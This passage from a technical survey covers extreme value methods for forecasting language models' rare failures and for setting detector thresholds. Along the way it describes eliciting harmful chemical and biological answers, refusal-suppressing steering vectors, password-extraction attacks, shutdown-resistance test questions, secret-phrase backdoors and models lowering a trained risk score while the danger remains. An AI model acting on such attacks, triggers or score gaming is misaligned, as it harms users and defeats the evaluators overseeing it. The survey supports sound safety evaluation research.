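A pair that passed all five checks also needed ξ estimates more than 0.10 apart, with non-overlapping 95% intervals. No pair met all these criteria. Three results would have looked publishable without the checks.

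The first was the pilot difference of 0.28 that shrank to 0.009 with more data. This was the difference between Qwen on 2,000 prompts and the same model after Zhou added random noise to its input representations. The GPD passed the goodness-of-fit test in every pilot condition, with p-values from 0.61 to 0.86. But with 100 exceedances, the test has little power to reject a poor fit, so passing it is almost no evidence that the estimate of ξ is right.

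In the second, more extreme false positive, all four models appeared to have tails with an infinite or barely finite mean when measured on the classifier's probabilities. Zhou then converted each probability p to its logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), and raised the threshold from the worst 5% to the worst 1%.

| Model | ξ on probabilities, worst 5% | p-value of fit | ξ on logits, worst 1% | p-value of fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
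| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.91 | 0.080 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.98 | 0.020 | −0.06 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.93 | 0.004 | −0.10 | 0.83 |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 1.21 | 0.002 | −0.18 | 0.25 |

A probability cannot exceed 1, so an infinite mean is impossible here. The estimate comes from the way a classifier turns logits into probabilities. Suppose the logit has an exponential tail, so that it exceeds l with probability C · e^(−l/s). The probability score exceeds x when the logit exceeds ln(x/(1 − x)), which happens with probability

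C · (x/(1 − x))^(−1/s)

When x is small, 1 − x is close to 1, so the formula is approximately C · x^(−1/s), a power law with ξ = s. When x is close to 1, it is approximately C · (1 − x)^(1/s), a tail with an upper limit and ξ = −s. The same data therefore give a strongly positive ξ at a low threshold and a strongly negative one near the ceiling.

For a sense of scale, let s be 1 and let the threshold be a toxicity probability of 0.005.

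| Score exceeded | Share of exceedances, exponential logit | Share under a power law with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 in 10.5 | 1 in 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 199 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.9 | 1 in 1,790 | 1 in 180 |

Only seven or eight of 1,500 exceedances would lie above 0.5. The two columns agree over the range that contains nearly all the data, so the fitted distribution is close to a power law.

For Mistral-Nemo, ξ on probabilities was 1.21 for the worst 5% of completions and −1.01 for the worst 1%, where 14% of the scores were above 0.9. Zhou attributes both values to the upper limit on probabilities. That limit explains the negative value, but it lowers ξ, so it can't explain the positive one, which comes from the near-exponential relationship between logit and probability at low scores. The advice to use logits for such classifiers holds under either explanation.

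Since ξ depends on the scale and toxicity has no natural unit, Zhou goes too far in calling the logit tail the true one. Detoxify also stops distinguishing between texts at the top of its range. It gave 0.9956 to a fictional murder threat and 0.9951 to a football fan's rant about a losing season.

The third false positive appeared when Zhou tried five thresholds on the logit scale. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, Qwen and Llama 3.1 8B differed in ξ by 0.139, with non-overlapping intervals, and passed the first four checks. No pair passed at the other four thresholds. The stability check rejected the pair because Qwen's estimate had a standard deviation of 0.168 across thresholds from the 70th percentile to the 98.5th, which is larger than the difference between the two models.

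### How much the negative result can bear

Five of the six possible pairs could not be compared because their averages or tail sizes differed too much, so the conclusion depends only on Qwen and Llama 3.1 8B. Their estimates of ξ differed by 0.095, just under the required minimum of 0.10, and their intervals overlapped. Halving the tolerances for equal averages and tail sizes left no pair to compare. Doubling them let in three pairs, all with differences in ξ of at most 0.10.

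Zhou acknowledges that the decision rule detects a true difference of 0.10 only about 46% of the time in simulations with 1,500 or more exceedances. The final comparison has even less power because it uses only 300 exceedances, 1% of 30,000 prompts, which is below the study's own minimum of 500. Zhou chose its 99th-percentile threshold after seeing the data, because the GPD fitted all four models only at that threshold. With 300 exceedances, the standard error for each model is about 0.06, and the chance that the intervals separate when the true difference is 0.10 is under 10%. The stability check also breaks down at the 99th percentile, because there is no threshold two percentile points higher.

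The study shows convincingly that a GPD fit to language model scores can easily produce a heavy tail, or a difference between models, that isn't there. It has not shown that toxicity tails are alike across models. It is a single author's work on one benchmark, and Zhou says that no true difference in real data has yet passed the rules.

Zhou also scored the same completions by how improbable their tokens were under Qwen, a measure with no upper bound. This worked no better, and the GPD failed the fit test for every model at every threshold tried. The highest-scoring text was web code, boilerplate and stray formatting markers, so the tail mixed different kinds of text.

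### Does a shape near zero rule out the theorem's heavy tails?

A shape estimate near zero does not rule out a heavy tail, as the log-normal and the stretched exponential show, but a confidence interval around zero can exclude some heavy tails. The stretched exponential S(x) = e^(−x^θ) is heavy-tailed for any θ below 1. Its local shape at the one-in-a-hundred level is (1 − θ)/(4.6 · θ), which is about 0.22 for θ = 0.5 and about 0.05 for θ = 0.8. The 95% interval for Qwen's logits runs from −0.13 to 0.11, which counts against θ = 0.5 but is consistent with θ = 0.8.

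A more direct check needs no tail index. Restricting a model to the top 1 in N of its own outputs, ranked by reward, gives a distribution whose KL divergence from the original is exactly ln N. We can therefore plot the reward level that one output in N exceeds against ln N. The plot is a straight line for an exponential tail, flattens for a normal tail, and keeps steepening for a heavy tail. It shows how much reward the model gains per unit of divergence over the range that the sample covers. It gives no information about rarer outputs, though, and for reward models the question is mostly about outputs that no random sample will contain.

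The theorem concerns the error of a reward model, so Zhou's estimates of the toxicity of ordinary completions do not bear on it directly.

### Measuring the size of the tail without its shape

Many evaluations do not need a tail index. They can use tail value-at-risk, also called conditional value-at-risk, which is the average severity of the worst cases, such as the worst 5% or 10%. Its advantages over ξ are that it uses every observation in the chosen tail without assuming a formula, and that it is always finite for bounded scores.

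In *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023) compare models by the average of their worst results. One model beats another if this average is at least as good at every cut-off, from the very worst outputs to the whole set. Economists call this second-order stochastic dominance, and any risk-averse user would prefer the dominant model. Since real models rarely dominate each other completely, they measure how badly each pair violates the condition and rank the models by that.

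They applied this to 12 models' answers to 5,000 instructions, combining eight automatic quality metrics into one score. Flan-T5, an early instruction-following model, came sixth by mean win rate, a common leaderboard measure of how often a model beats its rivals. It came close to last on the rankings that account for how badly a model fails, which win rate ignores because it counts a narrow loss and a disastrous one the same.

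Tail-aware ranking doesn't always change the order of models. Nitsure and colleagues scored about 200,000 completions from each of five models for toxicity, and their tail-aware ranking agreed with one that compared the models percentile by percentile. Both put MPT 30B first and Llama 2 70B last.

*SHARP* (2026) uses the same measure, comparing models by the average logarithm of a combined risk score over their worst 5% of prompts. The logarithm makes the average more stable, but a failure ten times as risky scores only 2.3 higher, so a few extreme prompts count for less than they would on the original scale. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) also uses this measure, setting limits on the tail value-at-risk of Detoxify scores. It calls these scores "long-tailed" based on a density plot, but its method does not depend on that description.

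Tail value-at-risk ignores the shape of the tail, so it doesn't determine the levels far beyond the cut-off. For example, an exponential severity with mean 1 and a GPD with ξ = 1/3, a scale of 0.44 and a starting point of 0.34 have the same mean and the same average over their worst tenth, 3.3. But the level that one case in 10,000 exceeds is about 9 for the exponential and 28 for the GPD. At one case in a million, the levels are 14 and 132.

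## Can a small test forecast the worst failure in deployment?

A developer who tests a model on 1,000 queries and then serves 100,000 needs to estimate tail levels beyond the range of the test. An ordinary pass-or-fail test that finds no harmful answers gives almost nothing to extrapolate from, because every result is zero. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead measured how close each query came to producing a harmful answer. Most of them worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models they tested.

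### A straight line through ten scores

A language model picks its words partly at random, so a query that it refuses today may get a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. That rate is the query's elicitation probability p. Jones and colleagues convert it to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which spreads the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line. Adding ln 2, or about 0.69, to the score replaces p with its square root. Equal steps up the scale therefore take p from 10^(−12) to 10^(−6), 10^(−3), 3%, 18% and 42%.

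The forecast then takes four steps:

1. Estimate p for each of the m test queries and convert it to a score.
2. Keep the ten highest scores. About i/m of all queries score above the i-th highest, which gives an estimate of the survival function S at ten points.
3. Fit the line ln S(ψ) = aψ + b to those ten points by least squares. The slope a is negative.
4. Set S to 1/n and solve for the score that one query in n exceeds, which is −(ln n + b)/a. (The paper prints ln n − b, a sign slip.)

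Converting this score back to a probability gives

−ln p = C · n^(−1/|a|)

where C is a constant that depends on a and b. Suppose the one-in-100 query has p = 1%, so that −ln p is 4.61. If the slope is −2, a hundred times as many queries divide this by √100, leaving 0.46, and the one-in-10,000 query has p = e^(−0.46), or 63%. If the slope is −4, they divide it by only 3.16, and p is 23%.

| Queries n | p that one query in n exceeds, slope −2 | The same, slope −4 |
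|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 23% |
| 1,000,000 | 95% | 63% |

This formula is the power law that Jones and colleagues report. It relates −ln p to the number of queries and does not mean that harm is heavy-tailed. The calculation does not include how bad a harmful answer is, and p has a light tail because it is bounded. Under the fitted line, the shape parameter of p is −1/|a|, which is −0.5 when the slope a is −2.

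The line is exact if the scores have an exponential tail, the simplest member of the Gumbel class. The limit theorem would also allow a Fréchet or reversed Weibull limit. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel by analogy with the scaling laws of training, where the logarithm of a model's loss falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of computing power. They suggest that searching through more queries is a similar kind of optimisation, which is a reason to try the line but does not prove that it holds.

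The line also has no upper limit, so whatever its slope, the forecast p approaches 100% as n grows. The method therefore assumes that some possible query makes the model misbehave almost every time. If no query could push p above 5%, the forecast would eventually be far too high.

Ten scores give only a rough estimate of the slope. Even for an exactly exponential tail and the most precise estimator, an estimated slope of −3 has a 95% interval from about −5.1 to −1.4. If p = 1% at one query in 100, extrapolating with the two ends of that interval gives p = 15% and p = 83% at one query in 10,000.

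### How the forecasts performed

Jones and colleagues first tested requests for dangerous information on 19 chemical and biological topics. Another model wrote 100,000 differently worded queries for each topic. In most experiments, p was the probability that the tested model would give one fixed harmful sentence, which can be computed in a single pass through the model. They made forecasts from test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with results on separate deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. For comparison, they also made forecasts by fitting a log-normal distribution to −ln p for all the test queries.

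The forecasts cover the highest p among the deployment queries, the share of queries with p above a threshold, and the chance of at least one harmful answer when each query gets one answer. That chance can be high even when no single query looks dangerous. If 100,000 queries each have p = 10^(−5), it is 63%.

| Forecast quantity | Average error of the straight line | Average error of the log-normal |
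|---|---|---|
| Highest p | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer (1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The errors are in orders of magnitude, so an average error of 1.7 means that forecasts of the highest p were off by a factor of about 50. But 72% of those forecasts came within a factor of 10. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute error in p stayed below 0.02. Increasing the test from 100 to 1,000 queries cut the straight line's error by 0.68 and the log-normal's by only 0.08.

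The comparison shows that a fit to the ten highest scores predicts the tail better than a fit to all the scores. It does not compare different extreme value families, because the log-normal alternative is a normal distribution on the score scale, and the normal distribution also belongs to the Gumbel class.

The straight-line forecast underestimated the highest p in 34% of cases, and the log-normal forecast did so in 72%. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they give a developer false confidence. Jones and colleagues consider a method unbiased if it underestimates 50% of the time. But even a tester who used the exact one-in-n level as the forecast would underestimate the highest p in 63% of deployments, because that is the chance that at least one of n queries exceeds that level. By that standard, the straight-line forecasts tend to be too high.

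The probability of one fixed sentence leaves out every other way of giving the same information. So in a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries, or 500 answers on topics where fewer than ten queries had produced a harmful one. They kept only topics where no query in a 100-query test had reached p = 50%. The forecasts of the highest p were off by 0.17 on average, and they were right 75% of the time about whether it would pass 50%. Sampling answers measures something closer to what a developer wants to know, but it takes a lot of computation, and 100 samples cannot distinguish a p of 0.01% from zero.

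They also tested the method on ordinary use. They gave a Claude model 100,000 different system prompts, which are instructions that set a model up for a particular application, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option was, for example, to seek power or resist shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest p were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal. On questions where no test prompt had taken p above 50%, which are the ones a developer would need to forecast, the average errors were 0.14 and 0.18. For averages over ten questions, the two methods were about equally accurate.

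These forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues also tested them only on deployments small enough to check against the true answer. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries with "only slightly more extrapolation", which seems optimistic. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion extends the line by 13.8 units of ln n, about three times the 4.5 units needed to reach 90,000, and nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far.

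### Where the error comes from

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, analysed how the straight-line forecast goes wrong. For large tests, they split the gap between the forecast score and the highest score in deployment as follows:

forecast − highest score ≈ noise + curvature − missing input types

They measure every part in units of the score gained per unit of ln n at the edge of the test. When the tail is a straight line, this unit is 1/|a|.

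**Noise** comes from the randomness of the highest scores in both sets. Its distribution is the same for every model when expressed in these units. With ten scores, it raises the forecast on average, because the usual rule plots the i-th highest of m scores at a survival probability of i/(m + 1), which is correct on average for the probability but not for its logarithm. In ln n, the highest score should be about 0.58 further out than the rule puts it, and the tenth highest only 0.05 further out, so the fitted line is too steep.

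When deployment is ten times as large as the test, the average overshoot is 0.79 units. With a slope of −2, that is about 0.4 on the score scale, which is enough to produce a forecast of 73% when the true highest p is 63%. This probably explains some of the high forecasts that Jones and colleagues found. A different plotting rule can remove the average overshoot but not the scatter.

**Curvature** causes error because the model fits a straight line to the tail. If the scores thin out faster than an exponential, the line overshoots; if more slowly, it falls short. For tails in the Gumbel class, this error shrinks relative to the noise as the test grows, but it may still be large at realistic test sizes.

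Missing input types can only make the forecast too low. If deployment includes a rare type of query that the test lacks, such as an optimised attack, the fitted line describes only the other queries. The fit can still look excellent, as it can whenever a sample lacks a failure type.

Differences between the test and deployment distributions add further error. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be arbitrarily close by standard measures, including KL divergence, and still have very different worst cases once the deployment is large enough.

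Schwarzer and Niekum then checked the forecast on real prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations that users had with ChatGPT. They scored each of its 85,601 distinct English prompts flagged as toxic by the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. They tested eleven open models with between 270 million and 32 billion parameters, and repeated each forecast 200 times with 44 test prompts.

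For all eleven models, the median forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was furthest off, the true highest probability was 5 to 246 times the forecast. This factor did not change steadily with model size. Among the Gemma 3 models, it was 55 for the smallest, 5 for the next and 246 for the largest.

These factors describe the worst deployment size for each model. The 44-prompt test is also smaller than any that Jones and colleagues used, so a larger one would probably do better. The failure is still serious because it occurred on real user prompts and in the dangerous direction.

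Forecasts can also be too high. Schwarzer and Niekum forecast from 5,000 WildChat prompts to 50,000 with five other scores, and the forecasts for four of them, including reply length and Detoxify toxicity, were too high on average. They think this is because several of the scores approach an upper limit, while the forecast line continues past it. The toxicity scores that Zhou studied had the same limit. But the explanation is tentative, because the errors varied considerably with the size of the test and changed sign for two of the five scores.

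### Training the model until the forecast holds

A better forecasting method cannot help if common queries carry no information about the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead, since the shape of the tail depends on the model. At each training step, they randomly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large stand-in for deployment. They fit the line to the test set, measure its squared error on the stand-in's highest scores, and adjust the model to reduce that error.

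Training a model to reduce the forecast's squared error can make the model worse. If the forecast is too low, training can raise the risk scores of the test inputs until they match the bad cases. In a trial without any safeguard, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest probability of failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore blocks any gradient that would raise an input's risk score.

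Schwarzer and Niekum tried such forecasts on two constructed problems, making dangerous inputs so rare that most tests contained none. In the password game, a small language model holds a secret word, and the aim is to extract it through prompts. Optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so about 87% of 44-prompt tests contained none. In the gridworld, an agent must reach a goal without stepping on traps, and about 0.15% of layouts contained many traps.

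| Improvement in squared forecast error on new tasks | Password game | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Training for an accurate forecast | about 60 times | 14 times |
| Ordinary training to reduce failures | less than 6 times | 15 times |
| Training for an accurate forecast, then correcting the forecasts | about 75 times | 52 times |
| Ordinary training, then correcting the forecasts | less than 6 times | 26 times |

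The correction rescales the forecasts and is fitted on the training tasks. The table shows squared errors, so a factor of 60 is about an eightfold drop in the error itself, and a factor of 14 is about a fourfold drop. In the gridworld, ordinary training did just as well until the correction was added to both methods.

The result for the password game is less useful than it looks because training also lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude, and at that level the accuracy of the forecast hardly matters to a developer. A gentler version of the training is a fairer test because it keeps the risk scores near their original values and limits how much the tail can be compressed. It cut the squared error by factors of 4.4 in the password game and 3.2 on the toxic WildChat prompts, where the forecast improved for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

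Schwarzer and Niekum warn that a risk score becomes less trustworthy once developers train a model on it, because the score can fall while the danger remains. Their score covers only the first token of a reply, so a model could learn to leak the password later in the reply. To check for this, they sampled 8,064 longer replies from each of the original and trained versions of a 4-billion-parameter model. The original leaked the password in 388 replies, including 170 where the leak came only after the first token. The trained version leaked it in none.

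An earlier experiment on the toxic prompts shows that a check can miss damage to the model. The penalty meant to preserve the model's ordinary behaviour was applied to the wrong token, one that opens the model's private reasoning rather than its reply. The forecasts improved greatly, but most of the replies Schwarzer and Niekum examined consisted of asterisks. They do not count those runs as evidence for their method, and they recommend testing trained models with measurements not used in training.

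### Importance sampling

Instead of extrapolating to failures that the test did not contain, a tester can make them common and then correct for having done so. This is importance sampling. To estimate the chance that a target model gives a harmful answer, the tester samples answers x from a second model that misbehaves more often. Each harmful answer then counts with a weight equal to its probability under the target divided by its probability under the second model:

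chance of harm = average of (P_target(x)/P_second(x)) · h(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if a judge finds the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the chance of a harmful answer is 1 in 10,000 under the target model and one-half under the second model. Five hundred samples from the target have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answers. Five hundred samples from the second model contain about 250, and if each has a weight of 1/5,000, the estimate is (250 × 1/5,000)/500, or 1 in 10,000. In practice the weights vary, and the more they vary, the noisier the estimate.

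*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applies this to single queries. It creates the second model by adding a vector to the target model's internal activations, which makes the model less likely to refuse. The method either mixes the two models' word choices or switches to the original model after the first few words, to keep the weights from varying too much. On 313 harmful requests and five open models, the estimates generally agreed with brute-force sampling and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

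Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, always choosing the most likely word. When it gave 10,000 random answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Rewording also had large effects. One request to Qwen2.5 7B had an estimated 1 in 5,000 chance of a harmful answer, but the worst of 25 plain paraphrases had a 45% chance. A test that includes only one wording of each request could badly misjudge the tail.

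The brute-force check used 10,000 samples per query, so it cannot confirm the smallest estimates, some of which are below 10^(−11). The method also needs access to the model's weights, and any mistakes by the judge carry over to its estimates. Like the straight line, it can miss types of failure that are absent from the sample. If half of the target's harmful answers are of a type that the second model almost never gives, a sample of 500 will usually miss them. The estimate will then be half the true value, and nothing in the sample will show the error.

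The straight-line forecast requires an estimate of p for every test query, and importance sampling can provide these with relatively few samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* tries this kind of forecast. It estimates p for 7,725 paraphrased requests, uses 30% of them to predict the highest p in the other 70%, and reports close agreement. But this was a much easier task than the one Jones and colleagues set, because the deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set and a random split puts paraphrases of the same request in both.

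*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests methods for estimating how often a random input makes a small model choose one particular next token, for tokens whose true probability was between 10^(−9) and 10^(−5). The models had one, two or four layers, small enough to measure the true probabilities by running about 4 billion random inputs. Each method had a budget of 65,536 runs, too few to expect ordinary sampling to produce the chosen token even once.

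Two of their methods were forms of importance sampling that use the model's gradients to steer towards inputs that favour the token. The other two extrapolated. The simpler one fitted a normal curve to the gap between the token's score and the highest score. The better one split the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts and treated them as independent. Pairing every observed value of one part with every observed value of the other turned 65,536 samples into about 4 billion artificial ones.

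Both forms of importance sampling beat both forms of extrapolation, and the normal curve was barely better than guessing the same number for every token. Wu and Hilton did not test the straight line, which uses different data, so their results are evidence only against the two forms of extrapolation they did test. They also adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to other tokens whose true probabilities they knew. A developer facing an unknown failure would have no known probabilities to fit such a formula to.

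| Approach | What it assumes | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line through the highest scores | Test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and the score's tail stays straight | A dangerous type of query that the test lacks |
| Importance sampling of answers | The second model fails in the same ways as the target | A type of failure that the second model rarely produces |
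| Importance sampling of inputs | The tester can compute how likely each input is and can find inputs that cause the failure | Failures that no search finds |
| Extrapolation from activations | Parts of the activations are independent, even in the tail | Parts that become extreme together |

Schwarzer and Niekum prefer extrapolation partly because deliberately inducing many severe failures may be dangerous, even in a test. Jones and colleagues object that searching for failures can turn up cases too rare ever to arise in deployment. This objection applies to a plain search but not to importance sampling, which weights each case by how likely it is.

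Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code 256 bits long. Finding an input that produces one particular code is computationally infeasible, so importance sampling would estimate that code's probability as zero. But treating the hash as random gives a probability of about 1 in 2^256 without running the model.

A model that misbehaves only when a query contains a secret phrase poses a similar problem. A search may never find the phrase, and straight-line extrapolation also fails because the phrase doesn't affect the scores of other queries. Estimating the risk would require a method based on the model's internal mechanism. Extrapolation from activations attempts this, but it was still less accurate than search in Wu and Hilton's experiments.

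## Do extreme value models make out-of-distribution and robustness scores more reliable?

Deployed models also receive inputs unlike anything in their training data, and a classifier answers many of them confidently. A common defence is a detector that gives each input an out-of-distribution (OOD) score and flags those that pass a threshold. Researchers have used extreme value theory to turn an input's distance from the training data into a probability that it is unfamiliar, and to choose the threshold. Others have used it to estimate how large a deliberate perturbation a classifier can withstand.

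### OpenMax

An image classifier with 1,000 classes computes 1,000 activations, one for each class. The softmax function exponentiates them and divides by the total, which gives probabilities that add up to 1. The classifier therefore has to pick a known class even for an image of something it has never seen. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, replaced softmax with OpenMax, which adds a class for "unknown". It needs three preparatory steps for each known class:

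1. Average the activations of the training images that the network classified correctly. This average is the class centre.
2. Measure the distance from each of those images to the centre.
3. Fit a Weibull distribution to the 20 largest distances.

For a new image, OpenMax measures the distance to the centres of the ten classes with the highest activations. Let W be the fitted Weibull probability of a distance no larger than the one measured, so W is near 1 for an image far from the centre. OpenMax multiplies the activation of the class ranked i by

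1 − ((10 − i)/10) · W

and gives the amount removed to the unknown class. (The formula in the paper has 1 − W where the text calls for W, which would penalise images close to the centre.) Softmax then runs over all 1,001 activations. OpenMax rejects the image if the unknown class wins or if the highest probability is below a cut-off.

Suppose an image has activations of 10 and 4 for two classes and 0 for the other 998. Softmax gives the first class a probability of 95%. If the image is far from both class centres, with W = 0.95 for each, the two activations fall to about 1.5 and 1.0. The unknown class receives the other 11.6, which gives it a probability of 99%.

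Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, an early image network, with 50,000 images from known classes, 15,000 from classes the network had never seen, and 15,000 "fooling" images, which people cannot recognise but networks classify with confidence. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than softmax with the best probability cut-off, a gain of 4.3 percentage points. It worked well on fooling images but often missed unknown classes that closely resembled a known one.

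OpenMax's results depend on the tail size, the number of distances fitted per class. When Bendale and Boult raised it above 20, OpenMax rejected more unknown and fooling images but performed worse on the known classes. A well-fitted Weibull distribution has W = 0.5 near the median of the fitted distances, so with 20 of 1,000 distances in the tail, about 1% of the class's training images have W above 0.5, and with 100, about 5% do. The tail size therefore works much like an ordinary cut-off on distance.

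OpenMax fits an ordinary Weibull to the largest distances, but the limit theorems do not support this choice. They lead to a GPD for the largest values of a single sample, and the Weibull in the theorem on maxima is the reversed one. The ordinary Weibull may still describe the distances well, but it has no more theoretical backing than any other flexible curve.

Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi (2022) dropped the class centres in *MetaMax*. For the training images of each class, their method fits a Weibull distribution to the highest activations of all the other classes. With K classes, each image supplies K − 1 values instead of one distance, which they expect to make the fit more accurate. But values from the same image depend on each other, so they add less information than K − 1 independent values would. They report better results than OpenMax on two standard networks, but did not test whether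 a plain cut-off on the same activations would do as well.

### Setting an alarm threshold

A detector that checks millions of inputs needs a very low false-alarm rate, often lower than the available data can measure directly. The usual remedy is to fit a GPD to the highest scores of familiar inputs. If a share p of those scores exceeds u and the target false-alarm rate is a, the threshold is the level exceeded once in 1/a cases, by the formula given earlier:

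u + (σ/ξ) · ((p/a)^ξ − 1)

Suppose a developer has 10,000 scores from familiar inputs, 500 of them above u, and the fitted σ is 1. The target is one false alarm in 100,000, so p/a is 5,000.

| True ξ | Correct threshold above u | False-alarm rate with the threshold at 8.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.1 | 13.4 | 1 in 9,500 |
| 0.2 | 22.5 | 1 in 2,900 |

With 500 exceedances, the standard error of ξ is about 0.045, so the data are barely enough to distinguish the first two rows. Allowing for errors in σ too, a fit with ξ = 0.1 gives a 95% interval for the threshold of about 8 to 19 above u. If the true ξ is 0, a threshold of 22.5 would almost never cause false alarms, but the detector would miss every unfamiliar input that scored between 8.5 and 22.5.

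### When the empirical quantile is enough

The simplest alternative is to set the threshold at the k-th largest of n held-out familiar scores. If a new familiar input comes from the same distribution, independently of the others, the chance that its score exceeds this threshold is at most k/(n + 1), whatever the shape of the tail. This is the basic form of conformal prediction, a family of methods that use held-out data to bound error rates. The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of held-out scores, so the rate for any one threshold may be higher or lower.

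Because k is at least 1, a developer with 10,000 scores cannot guarantee a rate below about 1 in 10,000. Guaranteeing a rate of 1 in 100,000 requires at least 99,999 scores. The table shows the typical factor by which each method's rate falls above or below the target when the tail is exponential and there are 10,000 scores.

| Target false-alarm rate | Empirical quantile | GPD fitted to the top 500 |
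|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| 1 in 100,000 | no estimate | 3.7 |

At rates of 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, using the GPD gains almost nothing and adds the risk that its formula is wrong. The GPD helps at the edge of the sample and is needed beyond it. However, the table assumes that the GPD fits perfectly, and that assumption is hardest to check at the rates where it matters most.

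### What recent detectors achieved

In *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass*, Asadi (2026) fitted a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the normal cases in seven public data sets, including network traffic, mammograms and handwritten digits, and scored each case by how improbable it was under the mixture. Asadi then used the generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) to set thresholds on the training scores for target false-alarm rates of 1% and 0.1%, and measured the actual false-alarm rate on new normal cases and the share of anomalies caught.

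| Data set (dimensions) | False alarms at 1% target | Anomalies caught | False alarms at 0.1% target | Anomalies caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDD-http (3) | 0.96% | 100% | 0.01% | 100% |
| KDD-smtp (3) | 1.06% | 68% | 0.07% | 67% |
| Mammography (6) | 1.08% | 34% | 0.16% | 20% |
| Shuttle (9) | 1.14% | 99% | 0.09% | 96% |
| Pendigits (16) | 1.12% | 19% | 0.16% | 1% |
| Satellite (36) | 1.78% | 61% | 0.38% | 51% |
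| Optdigits (64) | 4.13% | 15% | 1.21% | 1% |

The thresholds worked well in low dimensions, but on Optdigits the false-alarm rate was 12 times the 0.1% target. Asadi blames the difficulty of modelling densities in high dimensions. Reusing the training data to set the threshold probably raised the rate further. In 64 dimensions, one full covariance matrix has 2,080 free parameters, and the training set had only about 3,000 cases. The mixture will fit those cases better than new ones, so new normal cases look more unusual than they should. A threshold set at an empirical quantile of the same training scores would also be too low. Scoring normal cases held back from training would largely avoid the problem, with or without a GPD.

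An empirical quantile could estimate every target in the table. Asadi mentions this baseline but reports no results for it, and does not test rates below one over the sample size, where a GPD would be most useful.

The second detector, which monitors spacecraft, comes from *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026). They retrained it every month on the previous month's readings from two European Space Agency missions. They fitted the GPD to the top 2% of scores and aimed for a 1% alarm rate, so p/a is only 2. The shape parameter hardly matters here, because the alarm threshold is 0.69σ above u if ξ = 0 and 0.74σ if ξ = 0.2. On the first mission, with a reading every 30 seconds, a month could supply about 860 scores in the top 1%, which is plenty for an empirical quantile.

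Alcarria and colleagues also smooth the threshold, moving it a twentieth of the way towards each month's fitted value. It takes about 14 months to close half of a gap between the two, so the threshold in use can differ a lot from the fitted one. With a target of 1%, the detector wrongly flagged about 2% of normal readings on the first mission and 20% on the second. They caution that the target is not a guaranteed false-positive rate. Some of the excess may come from merging alarms less than six hours apart into one event.

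Spotorno, Fröhlich and Campos (2026), in *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale*, make the same point about safety monitors for systems such as vehicles. They call a GPD threshold "a fitted operating point, not a certified false-alarm guarantee". They say a developer who wants to rely on one should carry the uncertainty in the fitted parameters through to the threshold and allow for clusters of high scores. They also recommend then testing the threshold once on untouched data and reporting the false-alarm rate with an interval. If the fit is unstable or conditions change, they recommend recalibrating the monitor or switching to a conservative fallback.

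That test needs a lot of data at the low false-alarm rates for which people want a GPD. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, a developer needs about 300,000 familiar inputs with no alarms. A developer with that many inputs could have set the threshold with an empirical quantile. The GPD threshold is therefore most useful as a provisional setting while the data accumulate.

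### Familiar data cannot measure missed detections

A detector that meets its target false-alarm rate exactly may still miss many unfamiliar inputs. In Asadi's table, Shuttle and Pendigits have almost the same false-alarm rate at the 1% target, but the detector caught 99% of the anomalies in one and 19% in the other. A better fit to the normal scores could not have revealed this difference, because the difference depends on the anomalies' scores.

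Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, draw this distinction for a detector that does not use extreme value theory. Their generative model maps each image back to the random noise that would have generated it. Noise from a familiar image should look like independent draws from a normal distribution, and the detector tests whether it does. They set the alarm threshold using the scores of familiar images, which is enough to choose a false-alarm rate, but trading false alarms against missed detections would require unfamiliar images. With a poorer generative model, the detector would miss more unfamiliar images, but its false-alarm rate would not rise.

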